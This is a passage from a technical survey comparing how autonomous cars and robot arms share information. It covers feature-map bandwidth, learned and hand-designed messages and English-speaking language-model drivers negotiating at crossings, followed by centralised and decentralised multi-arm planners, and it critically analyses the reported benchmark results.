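Each receiver fuses the maps using a form of the message-passing equation for graph networks. The function $\phi$ shifts a neighbour's map and compares it with the receiver's, $\bigoplus$ takes the mean, and $\psi$ controls how much of the result to keep. The cars transmit only once, and each receiver repeats the update on its own computer.

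The shift is sensitive to small errors. If the sender's heading is off by 1°, a vehicle 70 metres away appears 1.2 metres to the side of its true position. The shifted outline of a car two metres wide then covers only 39% of the real one. The fusion step also assumes that both cars use compatible networks, which cars from different makers may not.

When the alignment is good, sharing helps most with vehicles that the receiver's own lidar barely detects or misses entirely. For vehicles that returned at most six laser points to that lidar, including completely hidden ones, sharing raised average precision by more than 60%.

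### What the radio can carry

Take a feature map of 100 by 352 cells, with 64 numbers of 4 bytes in each cell. One frame contains

$$100 \times 352 \times 64 \times 4 = 9{,}011{,}200 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 9 MB. Ten frames a second make about 720 Mbit/s. That is ten times the 73 Mbit/s that *MR3D-Net* (2024) gives for raw lidar points on OPV2V, a widely used simulated dataset, so a feature map saves data only if the sender compresses it. *V2X-DSC* (2026) puts the capacity of DSRC, an older radio standard for vehicles, at about 10 Mbit/s. For the newer C-V2X, it gives 50 to 100 Mbit/s, which all cars in the area have to share.

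Most cells show empty road, so the sender can leave them out. If it sends only 1% of the cells, or 352, they take up 90 KB and their positions add less than 1 KB. The data rate then falls to about 7.3 Mbit/s.

Where2comm chooses the cells with a *confidence map* $C_i$, which gives the probability that car $i$ assigns to an object in each cell. Car $j$ sends a request map $1 - C_j$, which is high where it has detected nothing. Car $i$ then scores each cell by

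$$C_i \times (1 - C_j)$$

and sends the highest-scoring cells that fit the available bandwidth. Suppose the sender is 90% confident of the pedestrian behind the van and the receiver only 10%. That cell scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A lorry that both detect with 90% confidence scores only 0.09, and a patch of road where both are 5% confident scores about 0.05. In the first exchange the sender has no requests yet, so it goes by its own confidence.

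On OPV2V, Hu and colleagues matched the accuracy of the best earlier method while sending over 100,000 times less data. On DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit, they sent 105 times less. But the method loses some of the advantage of sharing feature maps, because a sender with only faint evidence of a pedestrian assigns that cell a low confidence and may never send it.

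V2VNet now serves mainly as a baseline, and newer methods have refined Where2comm's idea. EffiComm (2025) drops low-confidence cells, then uses a graph network to decide how much more of each map to cut. CoSDH matches what one car can supply with what another needs, and sends a mixture of features and detected objects. Other systems, such as CodeFilling, replace each cell's numbers with an index into a codebook that both cars hold. Yang and colleagues shrink the whole grid and let the receiver rebuild it using its own view. That view improved their results considerably, but it can't help much behind the van, where the receiver sees nothing.

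Real radios carry much less than their nominal capacity. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, June 2026) provides recordings of three cars and a roadside unit in 24 scenes at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, along with measurements of the C-V2X links between them. Its delivery times for the two methods that send the least data imply a rate of about 1.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, the 9 MB map would take 45 seconds to arrive, and even the 1% version would take almost half a second.

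They retrained several methods on these recordings and scored each one twice, once with an unlimited network and once with the measured radio. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 1, with all four participants sharing.

| Method | Data per frame | Delivery time | Unlimited network | Measured radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | none | none | 0.18–0.24 | 0.18–0.24 |
| V2VNet (2020) | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
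| CoBEVT (2022) | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoSDH (2025) | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

With an unlimited network, every method at least triples the score of a single car. With the measured radio, V2VNet loses its entire gain because its maps are almost two minutes old when they arrive. Adding partners made the result worse, since they compete for the same channel. The comparison puts V2VNet at a disadvantage because it sends 10 MB per partner here, apparently without its original compression. CoSDH keeps most of its gain, but a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres during its 0.9-second delay. Wu and colleagues consider such delays too long for safety-critical reactions.

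The single-car scores are also a weak baseline, since a stronger network that used one car's lidar and camera scored at least 0.42 without any sharing. The recordings so far have labels only for cars, so this benchmark can't show whether sharing would reveal the pedestrian either.

### Better detection and better driving

None of the scores so far measures how well a car drives. Even V2VNet's "trajectory collision rate" only counts overlaps between the paths predicted for other vehicles, and no car acts on those predictions. A car may detect more and drive no better, perhaps because it would have slowed down for the van anyway or because its planner doesn't use the extra detections. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) cites a finding from MDrive, a 2026 benchmark of simulated driving, that better shared perception doesn't necessarily improve planning.

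You, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-WAM*, measured planning directly in September 2026. Their roadside unit compresses its feature map into 12 layers of 64 by 64 cells and *quantises* it, meaning that it rounds each number $C$ in a layer to one of 255 levels:

$$s = \frac{\max |C|}{127}, \qquad q = \text{round}\left(\frac{C}{s}\right)$$

If the largest number in a layer is 2.54, the step size $s$ is 0.02. The roadside unit then sends 1.234 as $q = 62$, and the car decodes it as $62 \times 0.02 = 1.24$. Each $q$ fits into one byte, so a message takes 49,200 bytes, including the 12 step sizes. Sending two messages a second takes 0.79 Mbit/s, about half of what the radios in *CooperScene* delivered.

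The car multiplies each cell of the message by a learned reliability between 0 and 1 and gives the whole message less weight if it is old. Its planner then proposes six paths, picks one, predicts how the surrounding traffic will move if the car follows it, and adjusts the path.

You et al. tested this on V2X-Seq-SPD, which contains recordings from 95 real traffic scenes. They measured how far the planned path was from the one the recorded car took, and how often the planned path ran into another road user's recorded position. They averaged both measures over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

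| Planner | Distance from recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, no sharing | 1.69 m | 0.99% |
| V2VNet | 2.58 m | 0.88% |
| UniMM-V2X, best earlier cooperative method | 1.49 m | 0.12% |
| V2X-WAM without the roadside message | 1.11 m | 0.05% |
| V2X-WAM without reliability weights | 1.22 m | 0.10% |
| V2X-WAM | 0.97 m | 0.01% |

V2X-WAM's paths are 0.52 metres closer to the recorded ones than UniMM-V2X's. Without the roadside message they are still 0.38 metres closer, so most of the improvement comes from a better planner. The message also helps, but when the reliability weights were removed, the planner did worse with the message than without it.

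This was an *open-loop* test, in which the car never drives the path it has planned and the recorded traffic can't react. A path that differs from the recorded one may be just as safe. The collision rates are also so low that they are probably based on a few cases.

Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, ran *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's decisions change what happens next, in simulation in November 2026. They had already found a likely reason why planners make poor use of shared information. Many planners learn by copying an expert driver. In training data for V2Xverse, a simulated driving benchmark, the expert braked for 7,158 causes, and the car itself could see 97.7% of them when the braking began. The expert never braked for anything ahead that only a roadside unit could see, so a planner that copies this driver has no examples of when to act on a warning.

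CoSel therefore keeps shared information out of the planner. The planner proposes many paths and speeds from the car's own cameras. A separate network takes the objects detected by the car and its partners and predicts several possible futures for each. CoSel then calculates the probability that candidate $c$ is safe:

$$P_c = \prod_i \Big[(1 - e_i) + e_i \sum_m w_{im}\, s_c(i,m)\Big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the probability that object $i$ exists, $w_{im}$ is the probability of its future $m$, and $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if the candidate avoids a collision in that future and 0 otherwise. Suppose a roadside unit reports someone standing behind the van, with $e = 0.9$ and a 60% chance of stepping out, and driving on at the same speed is safe only if the person stays put. Then $P_c = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. CoSel requires $P_c$ to be at least 0.7, so it picks the closest safe alternative, usually the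 same path at a lower speed.

CoSel sends lists of objects and, between cars, planned paths, so its success is evidence for hand-designed messages, not learned ones. It was tested on 85 V2Xverse drives, using a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The planner alone scored 57.6. Checking its paths against the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from the roadside unit is 0.3 to 15.5 points, so the size of that gain is quite uncertain.

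Li and colleagues also ran CoDriving, an earlier system that shares learned features, on the same drives. It scored 63.2 with lists of objects, 59.1 with learned features, 56.7 with raw data and 55.8 with no sharing. V2X-ViT and F-Cooper, which also share feature maps, scored 52.0 and 50.8, less than CoDriving without sharing. Each method ran only once, so small differences mean little, but these results give no reason to prefer feature maps for driving. Sending object data also takes much less bandwidth. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) reports at most 141 KB per second for positions, speeds and sizes, compared with up to 200 MB per second for dense feature maps.

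The closest test of the hidden-pedestrian case is a set of 72 short simulated scenarios by Li and colleagues. In 40 of them, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk, a parked truck or a van. CoSel had a collision in 17 of the 72 scenarios and CoDriving in 19. Li and colleagues then removed all pedestrians from the car's own camera and lidar data, so that only the roadside unit could report them. CoSel's collisions rose to 19 and CoDriving's to 32. Without the roadside unit, CoSel would have had 51.

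The drop from 51 to 19 shows that a planner can use a warning well, but it applies to a car that can't detect pedestrians itself. A car with working detection often needs the warning only to react sooner. On the V2Xverse drives, Li and colleagues found 303 episodes in which objects reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of them, the car's own sensors confirmed the danger within six seconds, typically 1.4 seconds after the warning. Even an early warning doesn't reveal when someone will step out. Nine of CoSel's 11 remaining collisions with pedestrians who stepped out happened in scenarios that left the car about a second to react, slightly less than it needed to stop.

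These simulations assume that every message arrives intact and on time. There is less evidence from real driving, but *CooperDrive* (2026) reports real-world closed-loop trials in which shared perception helped cars anticipate hazards earlier, keep wider safety margins and need fewer interventions.

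## Can cars learn to agree on who goes first?

A warning about a hidden pedestrian can be enough to make a car brake, but two cars that can both see everything may still need to agree on which enters a crossing first. Researchers have tried to settle such conflicts with messages made of hand-designed fields, learned codes or English sentences.

Learned codes did badly in an early test on a simulated highway. Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues (2018), in *Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving*, put twelve cars on a road without lane markings. Each car had to reach its exit quickly without crashing, and all twelve shared one policy. The policy's network received 40 numbers about the car and its surroundings, including 18 lidar distances. In the version with hand-designed messages, it also received 21 numbers from each nearby car, such as position, speed, steering angle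 and recent path. The table shows how many cars reached their exits. Fog shortened the lidar's range.

| Training | Test | No messages | Hand-designed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Clear weather | Fog | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Fog | Clear weather | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Fog | Fog | 70.3% | 85.7% |

For cars that trained and drove in clear weather, messages added less than one percentage point and made trips about a tenth longer. Cars that trained and drove in fog gained the most, 15.4 points. But silent cars that had trained in fog did worse than other silent cars even in the fog test, so part of that gain reflects how poorly the fog-trained silent cars had learned. Resnick and colleagues explain this odd result by noting that only a tenth of the test's runs were foggy. The test is therefore a rough measure of driving in fog.

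The cars then designed their own messages in two versions of the experiment. In one, each car sent a fixed number of values whose meaning it had to develop. In the other, it chose which of the twelve hand-designed fields to send and left the rest at zero. Neither version beat the hand-designed messages, and the cars often ended up turning in one place for the whole run. The second failure is more informative because the cars could have matched the hand-designed system by sending all twelve fields every time. The messages could carry enough information, but training didn't find a good way to use them.

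### Learned codes without a leader

Learned codes have worked better on the grid junction that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced with CommNet. *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication* (Kontogiorgis and Bouroche, 2024) trained four systems on the easiest version, which has up to five cars and two one-way lanes. Each car sends 128 numbers, in two rounds, before every move. CommNet avoided collisions in 99.8% of runs, GA-Comm in 99.7%, IC3Net in 99.6% and TarMAC in 91.4%. GA-Comm uses a graph network to determine whose messages matter.

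The result shows that cars can share a crossing with none of them in charge. It doesn't show how much the messages contribute, because Kontogiorgis and Bouroche didn't train a team without messages for comparison. When they added moderate random noise to the messages after training, success fell by less than half a point in every system. Deleting some of the messages lowered success by 9.0 points for GA-Comm and 4.9 for CommNet, so the cars in those two systems at least react to what they receive.

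TarMAC lost only 0.01 points. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that its architecture makes it robust, but the result would be the same if the cars ignored their messages. TarMAC also had the lowest score before any disturbance, which fits the second explanation. With only one training run per system, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

### One sender for every car

Another way to avoid a tie is to have one sender address all the cars. In MAPS, a crossing system that Lifshits and colleagues presented in July 2026, a central network broadcasts the same four learned numbers to every car once a second. Each car combines them with its own position and velocity, then raises or lowers its target speed by 5 m/s.

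The cars receive no direct information about one another, and they run copies of the same network. If two cars had identical inputs, they could not get past the 50% ceiling. But their positions differ, so the same four numbers can make a car from the north accelerate and a car from the east brake.

A car gets a reward of 50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other second. The central network's reward is that of the worst-off car still on its way:

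$$R^M_t = \min_i r^i_t$$

Suppose one car gets 50 for crossing while another gets −5 for waiting. The average is 22.5, so a central network that maximised the average could do well while one car kept waiting. The minimum is −5, so a network that maximised the minimum would need to get the second car moving too. When Lifshits and colleagues used the average instead of the minimum, success fell to 80%.

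The central network and the cars' networks take turns learning, as described in the first section. Training starts with one car, and two more join later.

Lifshits and colleagues designed 18 traffic situations and rotated each to face all four compass directions, which gave 72 layouts. Five vehicles start up to 75 metres from the crossing at 20 m/s. Three of them follow the broadcast, and two drive through at constant speed without cooperating. During 900 training runs MAPS had 21 collisions, compared with 132 and 147 for the two earlier methods. It had none in the 100 test runs, though that result is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. In those test runs, its cars took 7.8 seconds on average to cross, compared with 12.7 for the faster of the two earlier methods.

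The system also worked with more cars than it had trained with. The central network had input slots for five cars from the start, and the unused slots held zeros. When five cars followed the broadcast without further training, all of them got through in 94% of runs. The other 6% ended in collisions, which happened in dense traffic or during turns.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the four numbers. Lifshits and colleagues kept the cars' networks fixed and replaced the broadcast with random numbers or zeros. Over 400 runs, the average reward was 56.6 with the real numbers, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros. Random numbers carry no more information than zeros, so most of the drop with zeros probably comes from the unfamiliar input. The 31-point gap between real and random numbers is a fairer measure of how much the broadcast helps. A collision lowers the reward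 by 300, so about one extra crash in ten runs would explain that gap.

The comparison with the two earlier methods doesn't isolate the effect of the broadcast either, because those methods not only lack messages but also learn differently from MAPS. The training schedule also matters. When Lifshits and colleagues trained the system in a single phase, success was only 80% with four numbers, and lower with two, eight or sixteen. Part of the drop they report for the average reward may therefore come from the schedule.

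A comparison with simple traffic rules would have been useful. Lifshits and colleagues ran rule-based drivers to make sure that every layout had a collision-free solution, but they didn't report how those drivers compare with MAPS. Each layout therefore has at least one hand-written rule that solves it, though different layouts may need different rules.

The simulator also leaves out much of what makes a real crossing hard. Positions are exact, messages arrive instantly, and cars can't steer around each other. With one decision a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres before the next. All the results come from a single random seed, and the central network can't handle more than five cars.

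It also has to know where every vehicle is, which requires good equipment at the crossing. One candidate is the roadside unit of Yu and colleagues, which uses a bird's-eye view of the intersection to eliminate blind spots.

### A learned choice with a fixed rule for conflicts

Cars can do without a central sender if they all apply the same rule to conflicting plans. In October 2026, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, combined such a rule with a learned policy. The first car in each lane goes through these steps ten times a second:

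1. It builds a graph of the vehicles it knows about and predicts what the human-driven ones will do.
2. Its network chooses Stop or Go, and the car broadcasts this choice with its identity and the time.
3. It ranks all the Go requests, its own included, with a fixed formula. A car ranks higher if it has waited longer, has more traffic on its approach than the conflicting approaches have, or is closer to the stop line.
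4. It goes down the ranking and accepts each request that doesn't conflict with one it has already accepted. If it rejects its own request, it stops.
5. It also stops if a human-driven car is about to cross its path.

At the crossing in the first section, two cars that both announced Go at the same moment were no better off than before. Here, both cars compute the same ranking if they have the same information, so the one that has waited longer goes and the other stops. If the rule rejects every request and the cars have been waiting a long time, it checks the rejected requests again and can let one car go.

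In a simulation with 90 vehicles, half of them with simulated human drivers, the system had a completion rate of 97.53% and a collision rate of 0.10%. The messages and the rule that resolves conflicts are designed by hand, and training only affects when a car requests to go. The results are therefore evidence for learned driving with designed messages. The system can't be ranked against MAPS because the two ran in different simulators with different traffic.

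### Drivers that write English

Cui and colleagues built TalkingVehiclesGym to test language models as drivers that negotiate in English. It is built on CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic vehicle physics. A program gives each driver a text description of what its car could detect from its position. Every half second of simulated time, the driver picks a command, such as "stop" or "speed up", and writes a message that other cars receive half a second later.

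In three of the six scenarios, one car can't see a danger: an oncoming car when overtaking a broken-down truck, oncoming traffic hidden behind a line of trucks when turning left, or a driver running a red light. In the other three, the cars' plans conflict because one has to overtake into the lane of an oncoming car, merge onto a busy highway, or cross a stream of traffic to reach its exit.

The drivers run on GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and learn without any change to its weights. If poor cooperation causes a crash or a standstill, CoopReflect, the method of Cui and colleagues, has the drivers hold a debriefing:

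1. Each driver reviews a few moments from its own record, mostly from just before the failure.
2. One driver proposes a strategy for the whole group.
3. The others comment or suggest changes.
4. Each driver writes down its own role and what it has learned. This text becomes part of its instructions for the next run.

Learning takes at most 60 runs per attempt and counts as complete after 20 successes in a row. The other drivers either got no training or learned individually, by reflecting on their mistakes or by storing corrected examples. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and then the collision rate, in percent. The remaining cars ran out of time. The silent column shows the silent method with the highest success rate.

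| Scenario | Best silent method | Talking, untrained | Talking, CoopReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, hidden danger | 4.4 / 62.0 | 4.4 / 91.1 | 94.4 / 1.1 |
| Red-light runner | 6.7 / 93.3 | 38.9 / 60.0 | 93.3 / 0.0 |
| Left turn | 35.6 / 64.4 | 14.4 / 85.6 | 92.2 / 6.7 |
| Overtaking, conflicting plans | 36.7 / 32.8 | 11.7 / 87.8 | 95.6 / 3.3 |
| Highway merge | 84.4 / 15.0 | 32.8 / 67.2 | 93.3 / 6.7 |
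| Highway exit | 67.2 / 32.8 | 46.7 / 53.3 | 81.1 / 18.3 |

Fluent English was not enough for the untrained drivers to coordinate. Some didn't tell the others what they needed, and some received a sensible message but didn't act on it. After the debriefings, the drivers did well in nearly every scenario. The highway exit remained the hardest, partly because the drivers sometimes found nothing wrong with a strategy that had just failed.

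In the scenarios with hidden dangers, the messages plausibly caused the improvement, since the driver had no other way to learn about the danger in time. In those with conflicting plans, the debriefing may explain much of the gain. It lets the drivers agree in advance on who gives way, and a convention like that can work without messages. Cui and colleagues tested CoopReflect only with talking drivers, so nobody knows how well a silent team would do after the same debriefings. On the highway merge, the results also varied so much between training runs that the gain over silent cars may be chance.

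The set-up also breaks some ties. An earlier paper on the same system, *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes a mediator that lets only one car send a message at a time when plans conflict, and always starts with the same car. In one recorded merge, the highway car announced that it was slowing down to open a gap, and the merging car replied that it would speed up into it. The exchange is sensible, but cars that meet on a real road have no mediator to decide which one starts.

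Cui and colleagues also tested Coopernaut, an earlier system that sends learned features from lidar data, on the three hidden dangers. It succeeded in 90.5%, 80.7% and 80.7% of cases, somewhat less often than CoopReflect. The comparison favours English messages, because Coopernaut had to interpret raw laser points, while the language models received an accurate description of everything in view.

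Speed was the main obstacle, because GPT-4o-mini needed about 10 seconds for each half-second step and the simulator had to wait for it. Cui and colleagues therefore used *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They collected successful runs from all six scenarios and trained the much smaller DistilGPT2 to produce the same commands and messages without writing out any reasoning. The smaller model took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds per decision.

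The small model did better than the best CoopReflect strategies in four of the six scenarios. On the highway exit, it succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 86.7% for CoopReflect. It had no collisions in the three hidden-danger scenarios, but when overtaking it was too cautious and ran out of time in 16.7% of cases. Cui and colleagues haven't fully accounted for delays between cars that decide at different moments.

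### When neither car gives way

Language drivers can also argue themselves into a standstill. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, describe a car that wants to turn left and another that wants to go straight. If each proposes a single plan and expects the other to yield, further talk just repeats the two plans. In September 2026, they proposed that the language model generate several joint plans in each round. The system then gives every plan $p$ a score,

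$$0.5\,S(p) + 0.2\,E(p) + 0.3\,C(p),$$

where $S$ stands for safety, $E$ for progress along the route and $C$ for how willing the cars are to follow the plan. The first two come from the paths the cars would drive, and a language model estimates the third. The cars adopt a plan that scores at least 0.85. A plan with perfect safety and 0.6 on the other two measures scores 0.80, so the cars would negotiate again. After three rounds they take the best plan so far. The limit means that the talks always end, though possibly with a plan that one car dislikes.

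At simulated crossings, CoLMIN succeeded in 78% of cases. CoLMDriver, an earlier system that negotiates over one plan at a time, succeeded in 72%, and CoDriving, the system with learned features from the previous section, in 61%. With pedestrians and cyclists present, the rates fell to 53%, 44% and 33%. Across all ten scenarios without pedestrians and cyclists, CoLMIN was only one point ahead of CoLMDriver, so considering several plans brought a small improvement at best. CoLMIN's lead over CoDriving is larger, but CoDriving doesn't negotiate, so the result doesn't show that English works better than a learned code for negotiating.

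### Sending probabilities instead of sentences

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmDrive*, keep the language model but drop the sentences. In their system, which they presented in April 2026, each car runs a small language model that assigns a probability to every manoeuvre. A car that is sure of its choice acts alone. An unsure car asks its neighbours for help, and they reply with their own probabilities and positions. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy

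$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and asks for help when $H$ exceeds 0.7. Suppose a car assigns 50% to going, 30% to slowing down and 20% to stopping. Its entropy is 1.03, so it asks. At 95%, 4% and 1%, the entropy would be 0.22, and it would go without asking.

The car then averages the replies with its own estimate and gives more weight to cars near the point where paths cross. If it is 20 metres away from that point and a neighbour is 10 metres away, the neighbour's reply counts twice as much. If the neighbour assigns 10% to going, 20% to slowing down and 70% to stopping, the average for stopping is

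$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.70 = 0.53.$$

Going and slowing down get 0.23 each, so the car stops.

In a simplified model of one crossing with a blocked view, a car without help succeeded in 68.9% of runs and took 145 milliseconds per decision. Help over an ordinary vehicle radio raised success to 83.5% but took 219 milliseconds. With a future 6G radio, Qiu and colleagues report 94.1% success and 151 milliseconds per decision, assuming the radio has a delay of 5 milliseconds and loses 1.2% of messages.

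Averaging makes sense if the neighbours recommend what the asking car should do, and Qiu and colleagues do instruct them to recommend a manoeuvre. But the paper also calls the messages "intent distributions". If a neighbour reported its own intention to go, averaging would make the asking car more likely to go too, which is wrong when only one can cross. SwarmDrive's results show that cars can help each other with a blocked view, but they are not evidence that averaging can decide who goes first.

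### Codes or words?

Message size hardly matters in this choice. At four bytes per number, a MAPS broadcast takes 16 bytes, the hand-designed highway message 84, and a learned message at the grid junction 512. The distilled language model sent between 28 and 298 bytes per decision. All of these messages are tiny compared with feature maps, and even at the 1.6 Mbit/s that the radios in *CooperScene* delivered, 298 bytes take only 1.5 milliseconds to send.

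Codes are faster than language. A car in MAPS needs about 3,200 multiplications to turn its eight inputs into an action. A language model has to run once for every fragment of a word, which is why the distilled model took longest in the scenarios with long messages. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than six metres in 0.45 seconds. Negotiation multiplies the delay. In TalkingVehiclesGym, a question and its answer take two half-second steps, during which a car at the same speed travels 14 metres. Short fixed words reduce the delay, but a vocabulary of "hold" and "go" is close to a hand-designed message.

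Words are much easier for people to read than codes. An engineer can go through the messages after a crash, and a human driver might one day exchange messages with the cars, although Cui and colleagues don't consider their messages ready for that. Codes are still partly readable. Lifshits and colleagues plotted the four MAPS numbers and found that broadcasts sent when two vehicles were within five metres of each other formed a separate region from the rest. The plot shows that the code contains some information about danger, but it doesn't show which car should go.

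A message can be readable without being the reason for a car's action. Cui and colleagues noticed that drivers learning from stored corrections sometimes wrote messages that didn't match what they then did. In the sample output the researchers published in 2025, the command comes before the message. A language model writes from left to right, so the message can't have caused the command. In the large model, both at least follow from the same written reasoning. The distilled model writes no reasoning, so its message could be plausible but have little to do with why the car braked.

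For the other cars, it matters more whether a message predicts what the sender will do. Cui and colleagues assumed in 2025 that drivers report their intentions truthfully and follow through. But even when messages are designed by hand, as in SIGN-MAPPO, a car may broadcast Go and then stop because the ranking puts another car first. The others can anticipate the stop because they apply the same rule. They have no such rule to rely on when a car sends a message in English that it will yield.

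Engineers can test both kinds of message without relying on how the messages read to a person. To check the sender, they can record each announced action and count how often the car carries it out. To check the receiver, they can use the message-swapping test of Lowe and colleagues. Lifshits and colleagues came close to that test when they replaced their broadcast with random numbers. Cui and colleagues read examples to judge whether the language drivers' messages matched their actions, so there is no figure for how often a car yields after announcing that it will.

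## Do robot arms need to send each other messages?

An engineer can often connect all the robot arms in a factory to one computer and let it choose every movement, because the arms usually have one owner and a wired network. Two cars that meet at a crossing, by contrast, usually have different owners and only a weak radio link between them.

Arms also work much closer together than cars drive, and two of them may hold the same object. This makes collisions more likely, but a shared object also lets each arm measure how hard the other pushes. *Learning to Centralize Dual-Arm Assembly* (Alles and Aljalbout, 2021) describes an earlier system that needs no link between its two arms other than physical contact. One arm pushes a peg into a hole while the other holds the part with the hole and gives way to the forces it measures.

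### Why joint planning grows hard

The position of an arm with six joints is a list of six angles, so planning its path means searching a six-dimensional space. Planning for four such arms together means searching 24 dimensions. With only ten angles per joint, one arm would have $10^6$ possible positions and four arms would have $10^{24}$. A planner can't simply handle each arm separately, because whether a position is safe depends on where the other arms are.

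Practical planners check only some of the possible positions. A common method, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), picks positions at random, keeps those it can reach without a collision, and connects them into a tree until a branch reaches the goal. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025), such methods are practical for at most two robots when they plan for all of them at once. Planning for one arm after another is faster, but each arm that already has a path becomes a moving obstacle for the next, and the planner may then find only a poor path or none. Someone also has to decide which arm does which job, and in what order. Factories still design these movements by hand, which often takes hundreds or thousands of hours.

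### One network for all the arms

Lai and colleagues' system, RoboBallet, does most of this work during training. Its arms have seven joints each and must touch a set of targets among obstacles. Any arm may take any target, in any order. A graph network has a node for every arm, target and obstacle, and every tenth of a second it outputs a speed for each joint, which means 56 speeds for eight arms. The messages between arms are numbers inside this network, which runs on one computer, so the arms don't need to send each other anything.

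The work per step depends on the number of links in the graph. With $R$ arms, $T$ targets and $B$ obstacles there are

$$R^2 + RT + RB$$

links. For four arms, 40 targets and 30 obstacles, that is 296, and for eight arms it is 624. Doubling the number of arms therefore roughly doubles the work, although it squares the number of joint positions.

In simulation, RoboBallet solved 95% of its tasks after 6 to 24 hours of training and kept improving for days. Going from four arms to eight cut the time for 20 targets from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds, a reduction of 40%, though Lai and colleagues report it as 60%. On a simplified problem with four arms, RoboBallet's plans took about as long to carry out as those of an RRT planner that tried every order of targets. The comparison is rough, because the RRT planner could ignore collisions between arms and RoboBallet only had to come within 2.5 cm and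 15° of each target.

Four real arms also carried out a plan that the network had computed in advance. This shows real arms can follow such plans, but not that the network can react to changes as they happen. The arms only reached for points and never held anything.

Alles and Aljalbout used one network to control two arms that fit a peg into a hole, with each arm holding one part. In simulation, training runs that worked reached success rates above 90%, even with a 0.5 mm gap between peg and hole. The researchers then moved the policies to two real arms without further training, using a 2 mm gap. The control method that had done best in simulation failed on the real arms, while one that let the arms yield to contact forces did best. Alles and Aljalbout argue that one policy for both arms is more precise than two, but they didn't train two separate policies to check.

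*CLAS* (Aljalbout, Karl and van der Smagt, 2022) made that comparison. Two six-joint arms lifting a pot need 12 joint commands, but the pot can only move in three directions and turn around three axes. During training, a network compresses the commands of all the arms into a short list of numbers that describes their combined action on the object. A decoder for each arm turns this list back into joint commands.

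After training, every arm runs its own decoder and its own copy of a shared policy, which computes the list from the object's position and orientation. CLAS therefore has no single controller, but all the arms need the same information about the object. Identical copies with identical inputs help here because all the arms should move the pot to the same place, whereas they were a problem at the crossing because the cars had to do different things.

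In a simulated test, four arms had to lift a heavy pot while random forces pushed it. The table shows each method's success over ten test runs, using its best training run.

| Forces on the pot | Separate policies, trained separately | Separate policies, central training | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 200–250 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 300–350 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A single network did well at the task when it controlled two arms but failed to learn it with four. RoboBallet can control eight arms with one network, probably because its graph reuses the same weights for every pair of arms. CLAS has been tested only in a simulator, which fastened the arms to the pot from the start, so their grips could not slip.

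### Telling each arm about its neighbours

Ha, Xu and Song (2020), in *Learning a Decentralized Multi-arm Motion Planner*, gave every arm a copy of one policy and supplied it with the states of nearby arms. Each copy receives 107 numbers about its own arm and another 107 about every arm whose base is within 85 cm:

- Seven numbers give the position and orientation of the base.
- Fifty give the joint angles, the positions of the arm's links, the position and orientation of its tip, and those of its target.
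- Another 50 give the same information for the previous time step.

A camera could measure most of these inputs, but not the target, which is where another arm is meant to go. Ha and colleagues call all these inputs observations, and their simulator supplies them instantly. In a real factory, at least the targets would have to arrive as hand-designed messages. At four bytes per number, a full set of observations takes 428 bytes, which is very little for a wired network.

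The policy trained on tasks with one to four six-joint arms. A task counted as solved if all the arms were within 2 cm of their targets at the same time and none had collided. The success rate was 98.8% for one arm, 95.1% for four and 90.5% for ten. If ten arms each succeeded independently 98.8% of the time, all ten would succeed 88.6% of the time ($0.988^{10}$). The success rate therefore fell mainly because there were more arms that could fail.

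Ha and colleagues compared their learned policy with a version of RRT that plans for all the arms jointly. With ten arms, the policy was 15 times faster. But it depended on that planner during training. Whenever the policy failed at a task, the training program added the planner's solution to the examples the policy learned from.

A policy trained without any information about other arms succeeded in at most 2.3% of tasks with two arms and in none with three or four. It also succeeded in at most 22.4% of tasks with a single arm, where there was no other arm to know about. Ha and colleagues explain that the policy learned to stand still because reaching out near unseen arms so often caused a collision. The test shows that training failed without the information, but not how well arms could do without it if they were properly trained.

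Everything ran in simulation, including a demonstration in which four arms picked up objects and dropped them into a bin. The arms succeeded in 78.3% of 500 runs, a figure that leaves out runs in which an arm knocked over an object or hit the bin.

### Coordinating by watching

Kashyap and colleagues found that messages added almost nothing to a simple handover when both arms had an overhead camera. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination*, removed the shared camera as well. In their system, CLS-DP, each simulated arm has only its own camera and joint readings, plus a written instruction shared by all the arms.

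During training, one network receives the movements that all the arms will make over the next eight steps and compresses them into 256 numbers, $z$. A second network has to predict $z$ from one arm's camera image and the instruction. Training minimises

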